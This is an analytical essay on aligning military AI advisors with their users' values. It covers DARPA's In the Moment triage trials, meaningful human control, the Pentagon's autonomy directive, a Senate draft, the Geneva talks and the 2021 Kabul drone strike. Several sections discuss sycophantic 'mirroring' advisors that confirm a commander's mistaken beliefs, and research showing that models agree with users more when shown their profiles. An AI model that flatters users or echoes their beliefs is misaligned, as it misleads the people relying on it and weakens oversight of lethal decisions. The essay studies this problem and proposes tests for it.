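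The argument for the hospital algorithm concerns whose values it uses. DARPA compares it with self-driving cars, whose developers decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. The driver cannot measure how far those settings differ from her own. A fixed setting may be adequate for driving, but a commander's priorities change with the situation. Any algorithm that ranks casualties has to weigh some factors above others, and if the weights are not the commander's, they are the developer's or an accident of training. On this argument, matching the algorithm to the commander returns authority to the person who will be accountable for the result.

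### Measuring a person and matching an algorithm

DARPA calls the characteristics it wants to match "attributes". They cover which outcomes a person prefers and how she makes decisions. Researchers measure them with probes, which are short dilemmas that the person answers.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduces 62 triage scenarios covering six attributes. The attributes include fairness (treating people alike whatever their group or past actions), moral desert (favouring patients with more moral merit) and continuing care (staying with a current patient instead of switching to a new one). Each scenario offers several defensible choices, which the scenario's writer labelled as showing a high or low level of the relevant attribute.

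Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, describe how to turn such answers into a profile. One of their attributes is the priority someone gives to saving the largest number of lives, and another is the priority she gives to how well survivors will function afterwards. Nobody answers every probe the same way, so the researchers represent each attribute as a probability distribution, a curve showing how often a person leans strongly, weakly or not at all in a given direction. They then compare the person's curve, P, with the algorithm's, Q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

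JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how poorly the averaged curve M approximates each original curve. The result is 0 if the person and the algorithm have identical patterns and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if the patterns don't overlap at all.

The curves are based on little data. Early analyses suggested that an accurate profile would take 30 to 50 probes per person per scenario, but one trial used about 12 per attribute and a later one used six. To compensate, Cohn and colleagues developed a method that estimates a person's profile by comparing her few answers with those of a larger group.

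The simplest way to match a model to a profile is to describe the desired attribute in its prompt. Hu and colleagues extended this by asking the model five times with a prompt describing, say, high fairness and five times with one describing low fairness, then counting the first set of answers as votes for an option and the second as votes against it. For Llama 2 13B, a small open model of the time, this raised the share of choices that fitted the target from about 50% to 83% for high targets and 86% for low ones. Hu and colleagues deliberately made the labels obvious, so these figures show that a model can be steered but are little evidence of how well it would imitate a real surgeon.

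Kitware, one of the programme's contractors, describes a later system in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses each attribute, and a simple distance calculation then picks the option closest to the person's profile. Suppose a medic scores 0.9 for "merit focus", the tendency to favour patients who aren't to blame for the situation. If the model rates treating a bystander first at 0.8 and treating the attacker first at 0.1, the calculation picks the bystander, because 0.8 is closer to 0.9.

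*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example of how much matching can change the model's recommendation. A thief and the person who tried to stop him are both hurt. The unmatched model recommends treating the thief first because his injuries are worse. The model set to high moral desert recommends treating the other patient, on the grounds that he has more "moral merit".

### Will people delegate to an algorithm like themselves?

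In the trials, participants first answer probes, then see decisions by anonymous decision-makers and say how much they trust each one. Researchers usually don't tell them beforehand that some or all of the decision-makers are algorithms. This stops attitudes to AI from distorting the answers, but the trials therefore don't measure how people respond to a machine they know was built to resemble them.

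The early results were weak. In a trial with 32 military medics, doctors, nurses and paramedics, Cohn and colleagues found that a closer match between advisor and participant did not significantly predict trust. After they simplified the scenarios and added injury-severity scores, a closer match predicted trust and willingness to delegate for the attribute about saving the most lives, but not for the one about quality of life. The match was predictive for both attributes only after the researchers rescored the same data with their new method. The new scoring may well be an improvement, but this result needs to be confirmed in a fresh sample because it appeared only after the scoring changed.

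*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) tested 263 people with no medical training. When the algorithm made the same choice as the participant in a similar case, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. The pilot defined alignment only as "did the agent do as I do", so it could not distinguish an algorithm that shared a participant's values from one that happened to pick the same patient.

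*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, reports a trial with the most relevant participants, 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. The researchers matched algorithms to participants on how much they focused on merit, favoured their own unit and were concerned for their own safety, and on whether they would search for more casualties or stay with the current ones. Participants put more trust in algorithms that were more closely aligned with them, but the correlations were small (0.22 and 0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in trust. However, when participants had to delegate to either a matched or an unmatched algorithm, they picked the matched one 85% of the time.

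The 85% figure meets the goal Kitware gives for the programme's second phase, which was to raise this preference from 60% to 85%. Because the medics had to pick one of the algorithms, the result shows that they prefer a machine like themselves to one unlike themselves. It doesn't show that they would hand 85% of their decisions to either.

Phase 2 began in April 2025 and was originally scheduled to last 18 months, until about October 2026, but the agency's programme page, DARPA's *In the Moment*, still describes the research in the present tense. Since Phase 2 began, contractors have extended the work to cybersecurity, where the competing priorities are keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping systems running. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes agents that defend simulated networks according to priorities set by humans. Britain has also used the methods.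 In October 2025, military medics at Colchester and Brize Norton reviewed decisions by a supposed lead medic whose priorities either matched or clashed with their own, and learned only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the March 2026 announcement from the British defence laboratory Dstl, gives no results.

None of these trials tested whether matched algorithms make better decisions. DARPA would reply that decisions can't be scored when no answer is right. But people also trusted and liked the affirming chatbots described in the previous section, even when the chatbots were wrong. People's willingness to delegate is evidence that matching makes an algorithm acceptable to them, but further argument is needed to establish that it makes the algorithm controllable or informative.

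### Control as responsiveness to reasons

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose two conditions for such control. They were writing about autonomous weapons, where many people agreed that humans should keep "meaningful" control but few could say what that involved. The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The second, tracing, requires that its actions lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it and has a proper moral understanding of what it does.

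*Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that, under the tracking condition, control depends more on how far a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and intentions than on whether somebody is operating it directly. By this standard, a person who approves a recommendation every 20 seconds may have less control than a surgeon who is asleep while an algorithm ranks casualties as she would want. This is the main philosophical argument for ITM, and I can't think of a rule requiring a human signature that answers it.

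Tracking favours goal mirroring but counts against belief mirroring. Suppose the surgeon wants to treat whoever will bleed to death first, and she wrongly thinks that is casualty A, when casualty B is bleeding faster. An algorithm that responds to her reason will recommend B, whereas one that echoes her belief will recommend A and defeat her purpose in asking.

Matching a profile is also a rough substitute for responding to reasons. A profile summarises past choices, so it may have no place for a new consideration that matters greatly to the surgeon, such as news that the hospital must evacuate within the hour. An advisor may make the same choice as the surgeon for a different reason. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) used each participant's own values to build one advisor that matched only the decision those values favoured and another that matched only the reasons.

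An interview study of physicians, *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, points out that tracking also requires someone to decide whose moral reasons, and which ones, the system should follow. If the thief in the triage example were a badly wounded enemy soldier, treating him second because he lacked moral merit would conflict with Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention, which allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment. A medic's preference for her own unit raises the same problem. An algorithm that copied these leanings would track reasons the law requires her to set aside.

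The hospital commander is a promising candidate for tracing, because DARPA envisages her working with the algorithm and adjusting it before use. But she needs to understand how it behaves, including where it fails. Participants in the trials saw only its decisions, and recognising one's own style in a handful of decisions falls far short of that understanding.

### Why shared aims make advice more informative

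The economists Crawford and Sobel (1982) reach a similar conclusion by a different method in *Strategic Information Transmission*. In their model, an adviser knows something that the listener doesn't, and the listener acts on what the adviser reports. Both know that they want somewhat different actions.

In the simplest version, a field medic has examined a casualty whose condition is equally likely to have any severity from 0 (minor) to 1 (critical). A surgeon who hasn't seen the patient wants to commit resources equal to the severity, but the medic always wants a little more for his patient, by an amount b. If the surgeon believed exact reports, the medic would exaggerate. She knows this, so she would discount exact reports, and the medic can credibly report only rough categories.

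If b is 0.1, the medic can credibly convey two categories, "mild" for anything below 0.3 and "severe" for anything above it. The surgeon responds to each with the average for its range, 0.15 or 0.65. With a patient at exactly 0.3, the medic would like 0.4, which is equally far from both responses, so he gains nothing by switching words. In general, he can convey N categories only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1, so he can convey more as their aims converge.

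| Gap between their aims (b) | Most categories the medic can convey | Surgeon's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 (no information) | 0.29 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 |
| 0.02 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 0 | Exact severity | 0 |

The typical error is the root-mean-square difference between the patient's severity and the surgeon's response. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found and corrected mistakes in the proof that such category-based outcomes exist, and confirmed the theorem.

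The result supports goal mirroring, provided that the medic has seen the patient and reports what he saw. If he only repeats the surgeon's guess, his report has just one category and gives her no information, however closely their aims agree. The model also treats sycophancy as a difference in aims, because an advisor that does best by pleasing the surgeon aims to confirm what she already thinks, while she aims to keep the patient alive.

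It's less clear how far the model applies to software. An algorithm that reports blood pressure accurately to everyone has no motive to exaggerate, and matching it to the surgeon's values wouldn't make its readings more informative. Matching helps when the algorithm has to reduce the evidence to a recommendation. The surgeon can interpret "Treat B first" more easily if she knows the algorithm applied her own weights than if it weighs lives differently.

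The model also doesn't settle whether the decision-maker should delegate. Deimen and Szalay (2017) study an expert who shares only some of the decision-maker's aims and chooses what to find out. If she delegates, he learns what serves his own purposes. If she keeps the decision, she will discount advice based on such information, and in some situations this leads him to gather information that is equally useful to both of them. In those situations, asking for advice works better than delegating. A programme that measures success by delegation could miss this advantage.

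### Whether a matched algorithm can still be a check

A matched algorithm can catch some of the surgeon's errors. If it has independent readings of casualty B's vital signs, it can alert her that B is bleeding faster than she thinks. It might also catch lapses from her own standards. After 20 hours on duty she may start treating whoever shouts loudest, and an algorithm fitted to the choices she made when rested could flag the difference.

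An advisor built to share the decision-maker's priorities cannot catch a fault in them, because it has the same fault. Some people notice such faults in themselves and would like help with them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), researchers interviewed people about who should receive a donated kidney. Some participants suspected themselves of bias, such as favouring patients with dependents because they were parents themselves, and imagined that an AI would be more objective.

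Other designs keep more of the check. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) describes REASON, a programme of the US intelligence community's research agency to build software that improves analysts' conclusions by challenging them. *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* describes software agents that carry people's values but use them to recognise morally weighty decisions and pass those back to a human. ITM does the opposite, since it aims for people to delegate the hard decisions.

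All of this depends on keeping the surgeon's values in the algorithm and her factual mistakes out of it, but the attributes being matched make that difficult. Matt Turek, then the programme's manager, told DARPA (2023) that they might include "how an algorithm evaluates a situation" as well as the values it uses to prioritise care. Cohn and colleagues list risk perception among the attributes that shape how a person reads a situation. An algorithm matched to the surgeon on risk perception would rate the same situations as dangerous as she does, so it would mirror her beliefs as well as her values.

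Even an attribute that looks like a pure value can also reflect beliefs. Suppose a medic who can treat only one soldier chooses a moderately wounded one over a badly wounded one. She may value both lives equally but think that treatment gives the badly wounded soldier a 10% chance of survival and the other a 40% chance. Or she may think the chances are equal but give the badly wounded soldier's life a quarter of the weight. Either way, she puts four times as much value on treating the moderately wounded soldier, and we can't tell from her choice alone which explanation is true. If her 10% estimate is wrong, an algorithm fitted to her choices may record the mistake as a value and keep applying it to patients who could have been saved.

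The later trials reduced this problem by showing everyone the same severity scores, which left less room for private estimates. But this also meant that the facts in those trials were largely settled. DARPA had excluded work on sensing and perception from the programme, so somebody else must work out how badly a real casualty is bleeding, perhaps in the dark and from a poor video feed. An advisor's independent judgment of the facts would matter most for that assessment.

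Kitware separates rating from choosing, which suggests a safeguard. One part of the system could estimate injuries and chances of survival without access to the surgeon's profile, and another could apply her priorities to those estimates. She would see both results. The first part must never see the profile, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that merely placing a user's profile before a question made models agree with the user more often when they shouldn't.

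A buyer could check this by giving the system the same casualties under two opposite profiles. The recommended order of treatment may change, but the estimates of blood loss and survival should stay the same. The published ITM trials measured choices, trust and delegation, and a system could do well on all three while failing this test.

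## The Pentagon's rule on "appropriate levels of human judgment"

DARPA designed ITM's algorithms to choose between patients. If a commander used a similar advisor to choose between targets, the most obvious American rule to consult would be Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed the first version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012. It required autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

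The Department of Defense kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it made minor revisions to the rule in 2017 and when it reissued the rule in full in January 2023 (*Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, 2023). An official quoted by the department described the reissue as "a clarification, not a major change". The think tank CNAS (2023) noted that the phrase had been central to the US position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations, and that changing it would have been very significant.

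The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so a commander cannot learn from it how long to think, what information she needs, or whether her judgment has to rest on anything beyond her initial opinion. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing the chance to clarify ambiguities in the 2012 version.

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The stated aims include adopting AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a rapid update cut back testing or commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have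 published an update, so the 2023 text is the latest public version.

### What the directive requires

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft is a typical example.

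Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Semi-autonomous weapons and some defensive systems that operators supervise are exempt from this senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

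The other requirements apply to both kinds of weapon. Developers must test the weapons in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt, and look for unexpected behaviour. The armed services must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment, and make sure they understand what the system can and cannot do. The interface must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show the system's status and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 version also requires that relevant staff be able to audit and explain the technology and data sources.

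The training and interface rules help make the human independent of the machine. An operator who knows when a system tends to fail is more likely to distrust it at the right moment. But the directive does not require the machine's output to be independent of the operator.

In fact, much of it requires the opposite. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and if it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Before development, the senior reviewers must also verify that the weapon's method of selecting targets accounts for the risk to non-targets, again in line with the commander's intent. This is goal mirroring, and it is clearly right for a weapon, which shouldn't act on any goals but its commander's. The drafters were worried about a machine that departs from what its commander wants, which is a different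 problem from an advisor that gives her what she wants, including the facts she hoped for.

The directive's definitions come closest to covering this problem. An "unintended engagement" includes force against people the commander did not mean to target, and unacceptable levels of collateral damage. The officer who struck a building she believed to be empty meant to hit the building but not the family inside, so their deaths could well qualify. The directive also lists "faulty human-machine interaction" among the possible causes of a system failure. A tester could therefore check whether a system's description of a building changes with the operator's expectations. But the directive does not require this check, and testing a weapon against a cunning enemy will not normally show how it responds to a user who hopes for a particular answer.

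### An advisor that isn't a weapon

All of this applies only if the advisor counts as part of a weapon. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that find and identify potential targets and point them out to an operator, provided the operator decides which to attack. If the officer's assistant runs inside a drone's control station and highlights buildings on her screen, it is arguably part of a semi-autonomous weapon, and the rules on testing, training and interfaces would then apply. If the same model runs as a chatbot on the headquarters network and gives her the same answer about the same building, it is probably not a weapon system.

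In 2023, the Pentagon revised its directive to explicitly exclude autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". The 2012 version didn't list this exclusion, although it too covered only weapons. The directive doesn't define "weapon system" and instead refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms.

Even if the chatbot counted as part of a weapon, that weapon would be semi-autonomous, and therefore exempt from senior review, because the officer still selects the target. The exemption depends on her choice, which is a less reliable check when her advisor mirrors her.

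This matters because advisory tools reportedly have more than a minor role in targeting. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes reports that US forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, combined with Anthropic's Claude, to identify priority targets in the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026. The software reportedly also helped select munitions. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company had no way of knowing how the military was using its tools and had not validated its model as reliable for compiling target lists. Directive 3000.09 would not allow a missile into service without comparable validation.

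Anthropic's restrictions had a similar gap. In early 2026, the company refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. Neither safeguard would obviously stop an officer from asking Claude which building to strike, as long as she gave the order herself.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software linking the steps of an attack should count as a weapon system in its own right. This wider definition would close the gap by bringing many advisory tools under the directive's testing rules. It would not by itself add a test for mirroring, because the directive has no such test for the weapons it already covers.

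### The Senate draft, clause by clause

In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to put much of the directive into law and add to it. The proposal was in its draft of the fiscal 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual bill that sets defence policy. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) traces most of the language to a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts to another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

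The draft might cover more than the directive does. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes it as applying to the military's AI as well as its autonomous weapons. It is uncertain how much advisory software this would include, since several clauses only make sense for a system that can act on its own. The table assumes the broader reading, in which the officer's chatbot is covered.

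| What the draft would require | Would a mirroring advisor satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Personnel exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Yes. The officer makes the decision, and the phrase sets no standard for how she makes it. |
| Commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force | Probably. She gives the order and answers for it. |
| Human operators can supervise the system | Yes. She can read every answer, but the answers will look right to her. |
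| There are ways to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe for manual control | Yes. She can close the program at any time, but has no reason to. |
| Controllers receive adequate monitoring data | Yes, unless "adequate" includes data on how answers vary with the user. |
| The system keeps records of target selection data and logic | Yes, but the records could expose the mirroring. |
| The system operates in compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and Pentagon policy | It depends on what those other rules require of advice. |
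| The system passes testing and evaluation | Yes, unless testers vary what the user appears to believe. |

"Ultimate human responsibility" is the most promising of the broad phrases. *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, Quiver Quantitative's summary of Kelly's bill, says it means that an operator can understand, supervise and intervene in the system. An officer who doesn't realise that her assistant is repeating her own view does not understand the system in any useful sense. If the final law kept a similar definition, a lawyer could argue that a mirroring advisor doesn't meet it unless users know that the advisor mirrors them.

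But the provision's supporters seem to have been worried about something else. A professor quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) said Congress was responding to concern about civilian deaths "without any clear human decision-maker in the chain". A decision still has a clear human decision-maker when the advisor mirrors that person. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also points out that the draft doesn't detail what human judgment would look like.

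The record-keeping clause is the most useful, because mirroring is hard to see in one conversation but fairly easy to see in a log. An auditor could rerun a question the officer asked, changing only her stated leaning, and check whether the answer changed. The log would need to include her exact words, any stored profile or earlier conversation, the documents the assistant consulted and the model version. A log with only the coordinates, the sensor data and a written justification would meet a narrow reading of "target selection data and logic", but the auditor could not use it to repeat the exchange.

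Investigators can also use logs to check past decisions. Suppose the assistant assessed 300 targets that the officer wanted to strike, and investigators later found that she had been wrong about 40 of them. If it agreed with her in 39 of those 40 cases and in 255 of the other 260, it agreed about 98% of the time whether she was right or wrong. By the measure Goldman proposed for experts, its agreement gave her almost no evidence that she was right. It is hard to find out when she was wrong, however, because the military may never discover who was in a building it destroyed and will seldom investigate the strikes it called off.

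The draft would also set up a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Mirroring would probably produce few entries there, so a unit with a mirroring advisor could end up with fewer reports than one whose advisor catches mistakes. If an independent advisor warns the officer about the family and she cancels the strike, the unit has a near miss to report. With a mirroring advisor that says nothing, the strike goes ahead, and if the mistake later comes to light, investigators may well record it as bad intelligence or human error.

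Other provisions bear on mirroring less directly. One would have the Pentagon assess how AI use affects "essential warfighter skills", which concerns the human's independence from the machine. Another would ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The draft left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban AI in nuclear targeting, so on nuclear weapons too it restricted AI's decisions more than its advice. Testing would fall to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two thirds.

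The draft does not seem to have become law by early December 2026. The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 (Breaking Defense, 2026) and sent it to the full Senate as S. 4784. On 14 July, a vote to move towards debating it failed, with 50 senators in favour and 46 against (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the bill the full House had passed with the Senate committee's version, which suggests that the Senate had not yet passed its own.

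A Pentagon memo of 30 November, described in DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), also suggests this. It sets out what the defence secretary could do if Congress passed no legislation for a new autonomous warfare command. The Senate draft would have created such a command.

Even if the two chambers agree on a bill, it may not include the clauses. Liang describes the version that the House Armed Services Committee approved as less detailed and more deferential. It would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive, but let it decide the details.

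### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for 13 years. An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons, was asked to work out elements of a possible agreement, without deciding in advance whether it would be legally binding. The group was due to report to the treaty's review conference in 2026, and in November governments agreed to start developing international rules. The United States has generally preferred nonbinding measures.

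The wording under discussion in Geneva is "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Unlike the American phrase, it makes explicit that the right amount of human involvement depends on the situation, and it adds "control". Neither change does much to address mirroring. "Context-appropriate" is no more a fixed standard than "appropriate", and "control" could mean that a human can limit where and when a weapon operates and can stop it, which the officer can do even with a mirroring advisor.

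A more demanding reading could apply the tracking condition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven. Under that condition, an assistant that calls a building clear because the officer hopes so is outside her control, since it follows her hope and not her reason for asking, which was to avoid killing civilians. A treaty is unlikely to include such a philosophical requirement, and the experts would first have to decide that advisors fall within their remit.

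They may well decide they aren't, since the talks are about weapons. Governments discussed the wider military use of AI in separate UN exchanges in June 2026, and Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing for those. It deliberately left out autonomous weapons and concentrated on software that supports decisions about force. It called for a moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until safeguards are in place, including meaningful human control, explainability and traceability.

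Its account of how such software weakens human judgment focuses on automation bias and on systems whose workings users cannot see. These are real problems, but safeguards against them would not necessarily stop an advisor from mirroring. Traceability would help for the same reason that the Senate's record-keeping clause would. Explainability could make the problem worse if the officer found her own opinion more convincing when it came back with a fluent explanation.

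### The case for leaving the wording open

The Pentagon's phrase has a reasonable defence. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, arguing that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. A ship's crew facing a salvo of missiles may have seconds to respond, so requiring them to approve each interception separately would be absurd, while a team planning a strike on a building may have days. A rule precise enough for one of these cases would be useless or dangerous in the other.

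The phrase is also limited to who has authority over the use of force and who is responsible for it. Other rules cover the quality of the information. The directive itself requires those who authorise or operate weapons to act "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, which includes a duty to verify targets. Weapons also go through legal review.

The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, might apply to the chatbot even if the directive's weapons rules don't. They commit the department to taking "deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias" in its AI and to testing it within well-defined uses. An official could fairly call a tendency to agree with the user an unintended bias. But the principles are less secure than they were. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to require vendors to allow "any lawful use" of their models,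 and Liang reads the order as implying that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints.

Defenders could add that commanders have always had staff who told them what they wanted to hear, and nobody expected a weapons policy to fix that. This is fair as far as Directive 3000.09 is concerned. The directive is meant to stop weapons from acting against their commanders' intentions, and it would be odd to fault it for not regulating conversation.

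The defence is weaker for the Senate draft, at least on the broader reading. If Congress applies the same phrase to military AI in general, it will cover systems whose main output is advice, and the quality of that advice will largely determine whether the human's judgment is worth anything. Software also isn't quite like a staff officer. A captain who has read the report about the family but tells the colonel that the building is clear can be questioned about it later, and he knows this when he speaks. A chatbot can't be held to account in this way, so only its developers, buyers and testers can push it to disagree.

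## The Kabul drone strike of 2021 and the duty to verify a target

Directive 3000.09 leaves the quality of a commander's information mostly to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought. IHL requires her to verify a target before attacking it. The American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is a good test of that duty because everyone around the commander read the evidence the same way. No AI advisor appears in the public account of the strike, so the case also shows how badly a group of people can misjudge a target without one.

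### Eight hours of watching one car

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, killed 13 American troops and more than 100 civilians at a gate of Kabul airport during the evacuation. The fullest official account of what followed is a briefing by the general who led US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the region (CENTCOM, *General Kenneth F. McKenzie Jr. Commander of U.S. Central Command*, 2021).

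In the 36 hours before the strike, commanders and the strike team received more than 60 reports of imminent threats, some of them conflicting. A recurring detail was that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla. Other intelligence pointed to a particular compound, and the military sent as many as six Reaper drones to watch it. On the morning of 29 August, a white Corolla pulled up there. Its driver was Zemerai Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The New York Times later reported that the containers he loaded that afternoon held water for his family.

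| Local time | What the drones recorded | How the team read it | What later emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | The Corolla stops at the suspect compound and its occupants collect a bag | The car in the threat reports | The car probably had no link to ISIS-K |
| 11:19 | Three men unload bags and jugs at another compound | It seemed to fit a report, received at about that time, of an ISIS-K leader dropping off supplies | The compound housed the aid group's office |
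| 14:00 to 15:47 | Men load the boot | Explosives | Probably water |
| 16:53 | A large fireball follows the missile | Explosives in the car going off | Most likely a propane tank behind the car |

The car backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport, the closest it had come all day. A man walked up to it, and the team took him for a co-conspirator. Two minutes after the car arrived, a Hellfire missile killed ten civilians. CIVIC, a group that campaigns for civilians in conflict, lists them as Ahmadi, three of his children, a cousin and five other children aged two to seven.

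The team had reported two adult men at the scene and believed the area was clear of civilians. Kaufman and Liebermann report in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that a later review found evidence, which the team had not seen, of children there two minutes before the launch. Three days after the strike, General Mark Milley, the most senior US military officer, still called it "righteous".

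McKenzie told reporters the strike was not rushed, since the team had followed the car for eight hours and cross-checked what it saw against the intelligence. He also said the team had no time to establish a "pattern of life", the normal routine of the people it was watching. Without one, the team had little basis for judging how often innocent drivers in Kabul pick up colleagues, carry bags or load jugs, and these acts are evidence of a plot only if plotters do them more often than other people.

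Suppose the team began with odds of 1 to 10 that this Corolla was the dangerous one, and then saw six ordinary acts of this kind. If aid workers do these things as often as bombers, the odds should stay at 1 to 10. If the team treats each act as twice as likely to come from a bomber as from an aid worker, the odds double six times, to 64 to 10, and the team becomes 86% sure. Seeing more of these acts over another eight hours would have made the team even more confident.

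### A review that recommended someone to disagree

The Pentagon gave the independent review to Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who had no connection to operations in Afghanistan. His team interviewed 29 people, and the full report is classified, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Said found no violation of law. He blamed execution errors combined with confirmation bias and poor communication, and Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021) quotes him calling this an "aggregate process breakdown". Roque's *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes* reports that Said located the flaw in how the strike team interpreted its intelligence.

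Said's main remedy was a "red team", a person or group in the strike cell whose job is to question its conclusions. *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (Baldor) quotes his example of someone pointing out that activity that could be nefarious "could also be very benign". That would have made the team consider how likely the acts were if the driver was innocent, which it had neglected to do. Said also recommended better procedures for detecting children and other civilians before a hurried strike. He thought better communication might have raised more doubts, but he wasn't sure it would have prevented the strike.

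Red teams may be of limited help, since deliberate contradiction helped people less than random examples did in Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle. A strike cell is very different from a puzzle, but an analyst who studies the video before hearing the team's theory would probably add more than one assigned to oppose it.

Critics thought the review was too narrow. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* noted that Said repeatedly warned against generalising from a "very unique" strike, but his own account raised questions about how the drone programme identifies people. The Intercept (2021) argued that the evidence behind such strikes is often "razor thin". In December 2021, the Pentagon announced that it would not punish anyone.

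In August 2022, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a wider response, an action plan on civilian harm that created a centre of expertise, placed specialists in military commands and called for measures against cognitive bias and mistaken identification. A formal instruction followed in December 2023. Under Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, the department moved in 2025 to close the offices that carried out the policy. Wes Bryant, who had worked on civilian harm at the Pentagon, told ProPublica in 2026 that there was "zero accountability". Civilian-harm specialists were the people best placed to do what Said had recommended, but Bloomberg found that they had not assessed a school in Minab, Iran, before an American strike hit it, and linked their absence partly to staff cuts, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

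### What the law requires before an attack

The duty to verify appears in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military one. They must also choose means and methods that limit harm to civilians. Under the rule of proportionality, they must not attack if they should expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

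"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time. A team that expects a car bomb within minutes can do less to verify a target than planners who have months.

Proportionality depends heavily on verification. If a commander believes that a courtyard holds only two militants, she expects no civilian harm, and almost any military advantage will make the strike seem proportionate. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, makes the same point about planners who think a school is an empty military building. Their calculation can be correct on its face but rest on a false premise, so one factual error can allow a strike to pass both tests.

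Article 50 of the Protocol also treats people whose status is in doubt as civilians, and Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for places normally used by civilians, such as homes and schools. These presumptions help only if someone has a doubt. The Kabul team had ample reason for doubt, including conflicting reports and no view inside the bags, but confirmation bias kept it from recognizing this.

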